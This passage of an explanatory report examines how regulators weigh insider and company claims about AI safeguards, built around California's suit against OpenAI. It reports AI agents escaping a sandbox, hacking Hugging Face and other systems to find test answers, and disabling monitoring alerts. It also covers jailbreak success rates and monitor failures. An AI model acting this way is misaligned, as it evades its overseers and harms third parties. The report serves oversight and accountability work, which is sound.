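# How regulators should adjudicate conflicting insider and company claims about AI system safety

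## The dispute over AI safeguards and the bodies that can decide it

A dispute over AI safeguards begins when an insider (a current or former employee or contractor who knows the company's safety work) reports that the measures meant to stop an AI model causing harm are inadequate, and the company replies that they are sound. A regulator then has to determine who is right and decide what to do, often while the company continues to train and sell the model. Regulators have little experience of doing this with AI. Some of the law they can use came into force only in 2026, and much of the rest is general law on honest trading and public nuisance that long predates AI. California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI is the clearest current example of such a dispute.

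### The Hugging Face incident and California's suit

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced an "unprecedented cyber incident". Agents running on its experimental models had left a closed test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a program that uses a model and software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) gives OpenAI's account of the escape. According to the state's court filing, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the incident involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days.

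Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said that the incident had not affected customer data. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers, but someone who read only one would misunderstand what happened.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. He cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. According to Xinhua, he wants court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of any resulting profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. The penalties would be trivial for OpenAI unless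 the court counted thousands of violations, so the orders to stop the practices probably matter more.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* chiefly alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta says the company builds safeguards into the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. He says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. He also accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies and misleading the public with assurances about secure test environments and constant monitoring.

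According to the California Attorney General, Hugging Face was one of several targets. He lists later discoveries of similar attacks on databases of widely used code, public information websites, foreign government databases that hold health records, and OpenAI's own infrastructure, where agents gained administrator-level access. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. Xinhua, citing the complaint, reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 incidents. The state will have to establish whether the two figures count the same kind of event.

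These are all allegations. Bonta pleads them "based on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that the plaintiff has grounds to believe them but does not claim to know them firsthand.

The complaint's opening pages rely less on insiders than one might expect. Bonta quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This forecast lends urgency to the suit, but it does not show whether a particular test environment was secure in July. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* relays a more relevant New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about model cybersecurity months before the attack and that the company ignored them. The newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate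 security checks. Such emails are more useful to a regulator than a forecast because it can compare a dated email with the test logs for the same week.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the incident, OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals. He added that OpenAI would keep working constructively with the attorney general, but the complaint accuses the company of stonewalling the state's subpoenas.

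Both sides accept that experimental OpenAI models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, which OpenAI acknowledged in a report of 26 August. They disagree about whether the precautions were adequate given what OpenAI knew beforehand, and whether its public statements described those precautions fairly. Pusateri's main point, that the problem is industry-wide, bears on the first question but hardly at all on the second, because a company can face the same difficulty as its rivals and still describe its own precautions wrongly.

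### Safeguards, safety frameworks and system cards

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from causing harm. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and filter their inputs and outputs. They monitor use, often with a second model that checks the first model's records and raises an alert. During tests, they isolate a model in a sandbox, a computing environment that in theory has no route to the outside world. They also limit who may use the most capable versions.

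These measures serve different purposes, and a developer may have good reason to switch some of them off. To learn the worst that a model could do, testers need a version that does not refuse, because a refusal to write an attack is little evidence of whether the model could write one. Removing refusal training for a cybersecurity test is therefore not in itself evidence of wrongdoing, but the test then relies entirely on isolation and monitoring, the safeguards at issue in California. Isolation and monitoring can also fail together. Boone reports that Bonta pointed to OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

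A safety framework is a company's published account of the risks it tracks and the safeguards it promises at each level of risk. OpenAI publishes the *Preparedness Framework*, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. A framework usually sets a threshold, such as the ability to give real help to someone attacking a well-defended network. The company tests each new model against the threshold and, if the model reaches it, promises stronger protection before going further. The company writes the framework and may later amend it, runs the tests, and judges whether the model has reached the threshold.

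A system card is the report that a company publishes with a model, covering the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. It often gives a failure rate, which is the share of test attempts in which the safeguards let through what they were meant to stop. This rate depends heavily on which attempts the testers chose, how hard they tried, who graded the results and which version of the model they used. The card may include some of these details, but it seldom includes the transcripts a reader would need to recalculate the rate.

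A safety case is more demanding than either document. It is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The idea comes from older hazardous industries. On 29 September, a day after OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company must be able to make "very confident safety cases and claims" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

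### Why the company holds nearly all the evidence

Anyone with an account can question a released model and record its answers, and researchers find real weaknesses this way. But this method works only on released models, with whatever safeguards the company has added. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models inside OpenAI's research environment, so no member of the public could have tested them or inspected the sandbox beforehand.

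An insider may have seen much more, including test results that never appeared in the system card, monitoring alerts and how long they went unread, exceptions managers granted to the written policy, and messages in which colleagues argued over a launch date. Some insiders ran the tests themselves. But they usually have only their memory and a few documents, while the originals stay on the company's servers. The company controls the logs, the archived versions of the model, the computers needed to run them and the staff who can explain the results. It also initially decides what counts as an incident.

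OpenAI supplied one of the most damaging numbers in the state's case, the figure of more than 80 incidents.

There are exceptions. A victim keeps its own records, and according to the state, Hugging Face alerted OpenAI to the attack. Outside evaluators, who test a company's models or review its safety evidence, sometimes get more access than the public. A regulator cannot depend on either source, because a safeguard may be inadequate for months before there is a victim, and evaluators mostly see what the company agrees to show them.

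### Investigating, licensing and deciding

Three kinds of public authority could take up such a dispute, and they put the company in very different positions.

An investigative regulator steps in after something has gone wrong or someone has complained. The product is normally in use already, and the regulator must gather enough evidence to justify interfering with it, so delay mostly benefits the company.

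Licensing reverses this by requiring the applicant to persuade the regulator with evidence before going ahead. A drug maker cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and a utility cannot run a reactor without a licence from the nuclear regulator. If an insider raises a concern, the regulator can simply ask the applicant for more evidence. Neither the United States nor the European Union licenses general-purpose AI models before release, so an insider who raises an alarm about one of them is nearly always asking somebody to investigate.

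A court or tribunal decides between parties. It can compel both to produce evidence, and its orders bind them, but it does not seek out cases and rules only on the claims brought to it. The questions before the judge in San Francisco are whether OpenAI broke California's law on business practices and whether it created a public nuisance, not whether its models are safe in general.

Some authorities combine these roles. The European Commission investigates AI companies and decides whether to fine them, though the Court of Justice of the European Union can review the fine afterwards. California's attorney general investigates, but has to persuade a judge to impose a penalty.

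### Who can act today

| Body | Documents | Testing the model | Changing what the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through its AI Office | Can require them | Can require access | Can require corrective measures and impose fines |
| State attorneys general | Can subpoena them | No settled route; a court may order it | Must ask a court |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Can demand them in an investigation | No settled route; a court may order it | Can issue an order after its own hearing, or ask a federal court |
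| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | By agreement | No power |

The AI Office has the strongest formal powers of these bodies. It supervises providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build into their own products. Its enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act date from 2 August 2026 and include fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. A proposed EU law, the Digital Omnibus, would postpone other parts of the Act, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay does not directly affect these powers.

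The Office also has a procedure, set out in an implementing regulation that has been in force since 10 August and is reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The regulation covers the technical means by which companies must give access to a model, the choice of independent experts, and a company's right to see the file and respond in writing to preliminary findings. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that insiders have a dedicated whistleblower tool and that the Office made its first formal requests on 24 August.

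According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that received requests. The inquiry concerns the Hugging Face attack and a separate episode in which an Anthropic model broke into the systems of three other organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing the Euronews report, says that OpenAI and Anthropic had each given the Office some documents before it made any formal request, but that the Office found them inadequate. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has confirmed the requests without naming the recipients. On 9 October the European Commission convened its panel of independent scientific experts for a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

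It is uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents. Constantin writes that lawyers told of the inquiry point to the Act's research exemption. The exemption covers research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market, and the OpenAI models were experimental. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a regulator might argue that a test that spills onto the open internet counts as such testing. The counterargument would be that the phrase refers only to deliberate trials outside the laboratory, and that nobody at OpenAI meant to run one. If the counterargument is right, Europe's strongest AI regulator has the least authority over the stage of development at which companies remove safeguards.

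Staffing is the more ordinary problem. The EU's new enforcement team had 38 people when McNeil (2026) reported its launch on 31 July. The research group Pour Demain, whose study Lawfare cites, recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

State attorneys general can sue AI companies without a special AI statute. Bonta's suit rests on general law, and at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT has done to children and adults, Boone reports. California also has an AI-specific law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, whose duties the next section covers. But an attorney general must win in court against a well-funded opponent that has most of the documents. Private plaintiffs can also sue, and Duball mentions a class action over the Hugging Face attack under California's computer-fraud law.

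The Federal Trade Commission, the U.S. consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. That power could cover a company that describes its safeguards falsely to customers. But the Commission has no mandate to judge whether a model is safe enough, and it may have little political encouragement to try. Duball notes that President Trump left it out when he listed the agencies that could deal with bad actors in AI, naming the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA.

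The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, employs technical staff who test advanced models, some of them before release, with the companies' cooperation. It cannot forbid a release, fine a developer or rule on an insider's complaint. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the US Commerce Department, began with a similar role and similar limits. Such institutes may understand a disputed test far better than the office that has to decide the case. A regulator can borrow that expertise, but the institutes depend on companies' goodwill for access and could lose some of it by taking part in enforcement.

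### The White House accord and federal law

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement at the White House, the *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. The companies promised to set up "robust internal controls", to have an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls work, and to create a board committee that reads the internal and external auditors' reports. Rugaber and colleagues observe that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to.

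Trump called the accord "morally binding". He said he would name someone to oversee it and suggested an oversight committee of about ten people, but the White House announced no means of enforcement. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was among the experts who doubted that relying so heavily on self-policing was wise. The accord itself says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

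Congress had not done so when the companies signed. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had a draft earlier that month that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The draft would bring the United States closer to licensing. It might also weaken the states, depending on whether the final wording reached general statutes such as California's Unfair Competition Law or only laws written for AI. At the end of September, however, Duball wrote that Congress was at an impasse and Trump still opposed legislation. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that technological change had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete.

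The accord therefore gives federal regulators no new power to settle disputes between insiders and companies, but it could still affect those disputes. If the companies keep their word, external auditors will report on whether internal controls work, and an investigator with subpoena power can ask for those reports. The public promise may also have legal force that its signatories did not intend, whatever the White House meant by "morally binding". Part of Bonta's case is that OpenAI's conduct did not match its public statements about its safeguards. A company that advertises its audited controls and then neglects them would be open to the same charge under state law or before the Federal Trade Commission.

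## Turning an accusation into questions that evidence can answer

An insider who says that a company's safeguards are inadequate may mean that agents escaped a sandbox and nobody outside the company heard of it, that a test was too easy, that the company broke its safety framework, that the framework requires too little, or that a published statement was false. Each claim needs different evidence. Server logs can show that an agent reached the internet, but not how much risk the public should have to accept. Before requesting documents, a regulator should split the accusation into five questions: what happened, what the tests measured, what the company's promise means, whether the safeguards are good enough, and whether the company spoke honestly.

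### The worked case

In the hypothetical worked case, a company promises in its safety framework that at most 1 percent of "serious misuse attempts" will succeed. Its system card reports 5 failures in 1,000 tests, or 0.5 percent. An insider tells the regulator that an earlier internal test gave 40 failures in 500, or 8 percent, and that the company left it out.

Chance could hardly explain the gap. If both tests had put similar requests to the same model under the same rules, samples of this size would almost never give rates sixteen times apart. But both figures could still be true, because the tests may have differed in at least four ways:

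- The requests may have been harder in the earlier test. Suppose expert attackers wrote all 500 of them, while the later test mixed 50 expert requests with 950 easier ones. Four failures among the 50 (again 8 percent) and one among the 950 would give exactly 5 in 1,000, with no change to the model.
- The company may have run the earlier test on a version of the model that it later retrained.
- The testers may have switched off the filters in the earlier test to see how well refusal training worked alone. The 8 percent would then describe one safeguard and the 0.5 percent all of them together.
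- The scoring may have changed. Perhaps the earlier graders counted any useful hint as a failure and the later ones counted only complete instructions. The stricter definition would have to remove at least 35 of the 40 failures to bring the earlier test within the promise.

The regulator in the worked case could put the five questions like this:

1. What happened? Did the company run a test that gave 40 failures in 500, and who decided to leave it out of the system card? Test logs and dated messages can answer this.
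2. What did each test measure? Which requests, model version, safeguards and scoring rule produced each figure? The regulator needs the transcripts and settings, and someone who can interpret them.
3. What does the promise mean? Is a "serious misuse attempt" one message or one user's whole effort, and does the limit apply to each type of misuse or to the average? The evidence is the framework's wording and the way the company applied it before the dispute.
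4. Are the safeguards good enough? Is a failure rate of 1 percent, or even 0.5 percent, acceptable given the harm that one success could do? This takes expert evidence and a standard from outside the company.
5. Did the company speak honestly? What did the people who approved the system card know about the 8 percent result, and would its omission mislead a reasonable reader? Drafts and approval emails matter most here.

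An insider can be right on one question and wrong on another. The company in the worked case may have run the test and left it out, as the insider says, but the 8 percent figure may come from a version that no customer used. The company may have kept its promise even though its safeguards are too weak, since it chose the 1 percent limit itself. Or the safeguards may be strong but the system card misleading. The regulator should make a separate finding on each question, because a single verdict on "the safeguards" would hide these differences.

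### Which incidents a company must report

Whether a company had to report an event to the government depends on both what happened and what the law requires. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

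The Act, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its responses), death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The fourth kind, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

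Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The public accounts describe no deaths, injuries or damage on the scale the Act requires, so the three harm-based definitions do not seem to apply. The deception definition is harder to rule out, because OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test, not one designed to provoke deception, so the exception for such tests may not apply. But the state would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, rather than just finding a way out, and that catastrophic risk rose materially. LawAI, a legal research group, considers it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered the reporting laws of California, New York or Illinois.

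The high threshold was a political choice. A California State Assembly analysis records that amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

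Snow's statement was only about reporting. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their safety frameworks and prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, and a company can violate either rule without anyone being hurt. An incident too small to report could still be evidence that a company failed to follow its framework or made false statements about its safeguards.

Other jurisdictions set different thresholds. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI companies' staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), lists the deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which sets out ways to comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign the Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within 5 days and serious harm to property within 15. If the AI Act covers the model, a breach that injures nobody could therefore be reportable in the EU but not in California. New York's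 RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours, but only for incidents that meet the definition.

### What a failure rate measures

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published with a coding model on 5 February 2026, shows how two people could easily cite different figures from the same tests. OpenAI had red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) spend 3,526 hours testing a monitor meant to block dangerous cybersecurity content. In one exercise, they submitted 279 reports of content they thought the monitor had wrongly allowed, and experts confirmed 132.

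An insider could truthfully say that the monitor failed 132 times. But 132 out of 279 is not its failure rate, because the red-teamers reported only suspected misses and the card does not give the total number of attempts. OpenAI also ran the exercises on earlier models, changed the monitor's settings during the tests, and later revised its definition of high-risk content. The company thought the newer model could change some results, "but likely not significantly". A regulator could check that judgment by repeating some of the attacks on the released model.

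How testers count attempts can matter even more. In about ten hours, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past safeguards, and scored 0.778 on a measure called pass@200. The measure treats a request as successful if at least one of 200 tries gets through, so about 78 percent of the requests eventually succeeded. If every request were equally hard and every try independent, the chance *p* of success on a single try would satisfy

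1 − (1 − *p*)^200 = 0.778

which makes *p* about 0.75 percent. Real requests vary in difficulty, so the average rate per try was probably higher, perhaps much higher. Still, under these simple assumptions, one person could report 0.75 percent and another 78 percent, and both would be right. In the worked case, the first figure would meet the invented company's 1 percent limit and the second would break it, depending on what the company meant by an "attempt".

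The law sets fairly few rules for how companies should measure risk. Under SB 53, a large developer that releases a new model must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, all of which it may do in a system card. The Act does not set a scoring rule or define what counts as an attempt. The EU's Code is more detailed about the quality of tests. Evaluators should have adequate access to the model, including a version with few safeguards if necessary, and Kodama and Chen note a recommended minimum of 20 business days before release. The Code also calls for independent external evaluators, except where a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

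### The Midas Project complaint and the meaning of a promise

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from models used inside the company. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if the company violates its framework, so the meaning of a sentence in that framework can become a legal question. Within weeks of the Act taking effect, OpenAI was in a dispute over the meaning of a sentence in its own framework.

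OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability under the *Preparedness Framework*. It had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but could not rule it out. The framework commits OpenAI to putting safeguards in place before it releases a model rated High (Fortune, 2026). The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had left out the required safeguards against misalignment. These are meant to stop a model from working against its developer, for instance by deceiving staff, sabotaging research or hiding its abilities.

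OpenAI replied that the framework did not require these safeguards for this model. In the system card, it said it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous and could suggest that they were needed for every internal deployment of a model with High cybersecurity capability. It said it had meant to require them only when that capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. Five months earlier, it had begun monitoring its internal use of models, but it reviewed that use only after the fact and acknowledged that such monitoring would not adequately protect against internal deployment risks.

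The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about what the framework meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and said "it doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

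OpenAI's reading is a sensible safety policy, because a model that cannot work alone for long is less likely to carry out a sabotage campaign or copy itself outside the company. But SB 53 requires companies to publish their frameworks so that outsiders can hold them to what they wrote. A regulator should therefore give more weight to how an informed reader would have understood the text before the release than to an intention the company first explained on release day.

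The Act also requires a company that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This duty did not apply if OpenAI's note only explained the existing rule. If the note narrowed the rule, OpenAI had to publish the change, and a later amendment would not excuse a breach on the day of release.

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, a regulator would still have to determine whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and the judgment of internal experts. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

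The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no outcome has become public. On 25 July, after the Hugging Face attack, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. The attack makes the question more urgent, but it cannot show what the framework's wording meant in February.

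In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher gives the Midas Project's side of several similar disputes involving other companies. xAI's framework barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing that rule, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Google had promised new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities". It released an update to its Deep Think mode that more than doubled an earlier Gemini model's score on a reasoning test, and said that the earlier evaluations still applied. It later said it had run further safety tests. The xAI dispute was over whether the rule covered the model, not over the score. Google's case also raises a factual question, because Gallagher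 suspects that the update ran on a new model.

### A broken promise and an inadequate safeguard

Whether a company kept its promises is a separate question from how well it protects the public, because some companies promise more than others. SB 53 mainly deals with promises. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the Act provides "disclosure of intentions" rather than verified compliance. It notes that SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have prohibited some deployments and required audits. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, adds that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

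Ziosi and co-authors (2026) offer a reasonable defence of this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report. They argue that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to set good rules early, while waiting leaves the public exposed. They conclude that companies should design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government should verify it. This can work only if companies make promises definite enough to check and do not weaken them whenever they become inconvenient.

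Gallagher reports that Anthropic published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* to satisfy SB 53 just before the law took effect, and that this framework defined levels of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them. The company kept its more detailed commitments in the voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy*. An insider who accused Anthropic of breaking the voluntary policy might therefore be right and still fail to show a breach of the framework that SB 53 enforces. The regulator should establish early which document contains the disputed commitment and which version was in force.

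An outside standard applies whatever the company has promised. The EU AI Act sets one for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Kodama and Chen put the usual cutoff at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code of Practice. Companies that have not, such as Meta, must show that they comply by other adequate means.

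The Code still gives companies some freedom to set their own goals. For example, signatories decide which attackers their security should withstand. They must at least include non-state outside attackers and insider threats, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company. A company could follow its own security policy exactly and still fall short of the Code because the policy ignored one of these threats.

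New York's RAISE Act is closer to California's approach, though it requires more detailed frameworks. California may move towards outside standards. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules that revive parts of SB 1047, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

Public nuisance law also applies an outside standard, though a vague one. A California court asks whether the interference with public rights is substantial and unreasonable, which involves weighing the harm against the conduct's usefulness. Whether the company followed its own framework does not by itself decide the case, but a breach may be useful evidence that the company recognised a danger and knew of a precaution.

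Florida's suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT shows how one set of grievances can lead to several legal tests. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* reports ten counts: four for deceptive and unfair trade practices, two each for negligence and product liability, and one each for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The negligence counts depend on whether the company took reasonable care, regardless of what it told the public, while the misrepresentation count depends on what it said.

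### Honest and misleading statements

SB 53 prohibits developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold, so a sincere executive who never checked the test results could still be liable. The regulator therefore has to find out whether the statement was true and what the company knew when it made it.

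General consumer law puts less weight on the company's state of mind. Under the fraud part of California's Unfair Competition Law, the state mainly has to show that the statement was likely to deceive the public, not that the company intended to deceive. The Federal Trade Commission similarly asks whether a claim or omission would mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. A company might therefore escape liability under SB 53 because its mistake was honest and reasonable, yet still be liable under consumer law. But consumer law protects people as buyers and users, so a regulator may find it harder to apply to a technical document that few customers read.

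OpenAI's note about GPT-5.3-Codex is evidence both for and against the company. OpenAI published it with the model and told readers that it was not applying the framework as some of them would have understood it, which makes concealment harder to prove. But the note is also evidence that OpenAI had noticed the problem before the release and went ahead. Near the start of the card, the company said that it was "activating the associated safeguards", and a reader who stopped there might have assumed that these included the disputed ones.

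In the worked case, the invented company's figure of 5 failures in 1,000 could be accurate and still misleading. If the company left out the earlier test because it had since retrained the model and fixed the weakness, the omission may be reasonable. If it ran several tests on the same version and published only the best result, readers would get a false impression. The system card's wording also matters, because "in our final test" is a narrower claim than "our testing shows", which a reader could fairly take to include the 40 failures.

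## Who must prove what, and how surely

A regulator may read every log and interview every engineer and still not know who is right. In the hypothetical example, the company may never have kept the transcripts of the test that gave 40 failures in 500, and its graders may remember the scoring rule differently. The regulator must decide anyway, because doing nothing leaves the model on sale. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle a question. The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be before treating a claim as established.

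### Producing evidence and persuading the decision-maker

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. The burden of production is the duty to present evidence. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and the party that carries it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered two benefit claims, one from a coal miner with black lung disease and one from a widow who said a work injury had disabled and killed her husband. In each case a Labor Department judge had found the evidence equally strong on both sides and ruled for the claimant, because the department's "true doubt" rule gave ties to claimants. The Court struck down the rule by six votes to three. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies hold hearings, places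 the burden of proof on "the proponent of a rule or order" unless another statute provides otherwise. The Court held that this means the burden of persuasion, so the side that bears it loses a tie, and an agency cannot simply award ties to the side it thinks more deserving.

A federal agency seeking to restrict an AI model after a formal hearing would be the proponent of the order, so it would lose if the evidence were evenly balanced. The insider would carry neither burden because he or she is a source of evidence, although a vague complaint may leave the agency with too little to start on.

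The burden of production can move during a case, but the burden of persuasion does not. The U.S. Supreme Court traced this idea to a Massachusetts decision of 1833. Once a party has offered enough evidence to win if the other side stays silent, the other side must reply with evidence of its own. Suppose the regulator in the worked case has the insider's copy of the results and a message suggesting that the company tested the version it later released. The company needs to answer, perhaps with training records that show it retrained the model after the test. If it offers nothing, it will probably lose, but if the regulator finds both sides equally convincing after seeing the records, the company wins because it does not bear the burden of persuasion.

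The Massachusetts court allowed one exception, for defences that the accused party raises. This could matter for SB 53's good-faith exemption for false statements. The company will have to prove its good faith if a court treats the exemption as a defence, but the Attorney General will have to prove bad faith if the court treats it as part of the offence.

The outcome of OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project could depend on who has the burden of proof. OpenAI had no robust test of whether GPT-5.3-Codex could work alone for long periods. The Attorney General would have to prove that the model could, so the lack of a robust test would help OpenAI. It would hurt OpenAI if the company had to prove that the model could not. In its guidance, the U.S. Department of Labor tells judges to keep in mind which party has the burden on each issue. An AI regulator should do the same, and tell both sides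 early what each must prove.

### The standards in use

A regulator needs the least evidence to open an inquiry. For a regulator with few staff, reasonable suspicion is a good working rule. The phrase comes from the American law on police stops, and here it means specific facts that would make a sensible person suspect a breach. An insider's dated account of a named test would easily qualify. US agencies may legally begin with less, however. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court accepted that an agency may investigate merely to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law.

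To issue an order after a formal hearing, a US agency usually has to find that a violation more likely than not occurred, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Steadman v. SEC* (1981). The Securities and Exchange Commission had found that Steadman, who managed several mutual funds, broke rules against fraud and conflicts of interest. It permanently barred him from working with investment advisers or registered investment companies. Steadman argued that the Commission needed clear and convincing evidence because the penalties were severe and the evidence of intent to defraud might be circumstantial. The Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two. It held that Congress had chosen the lower standard in the Administrative Procedure Act and that the wisdom of that choice was not the Court's concern.

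The Federal Trade Commission's own hearings fall under the same Act. California's civil courts also use "more likely than not" as the default standard, so Rob Bonta will probably have to meet it in his suit against OpenAI. The European Commission has no numerical standard. In competition cases, the Commission must prove the infringement, and the company gets the benefit of any doubt. Those cases would probably guide the EU courts on AI Act fines.

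Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard than the usual civil one but lower than the criminal one. Judges rarely put a number on it, though 75 percent probability is a common guess. California requires it for punitive damages. Congress could also require it for AI penalties. Where Congress has set no standard, the U.S. Supreme Court has chosen one itself.

"Substantial evidence" is mainly a test for a court reviewing an agency's decision, though it sounds like a still higher standard of proof. The court looks for "such relevant evidence as a reasonable mind might accept as adequate" to support the finding, and does not reweigh the evidence. If the regulator in the worked case found for the insider, a reviewing court might have to uphold the decision even if it thought the company's account more likely.

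The words "substantial evidence" also appear in the Act's rule for the agency's own hearing. In *Steadman* the Court read them differently there, because the rule requires an order to be "in accordance with" the evidence, which implies weighing one side against the other. A regulator who mistakenly applied the reviewing court's test could penalise a company on evidence that a reasonable person might accept, even though the company's evidence was stronger.

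### The probability at which to act

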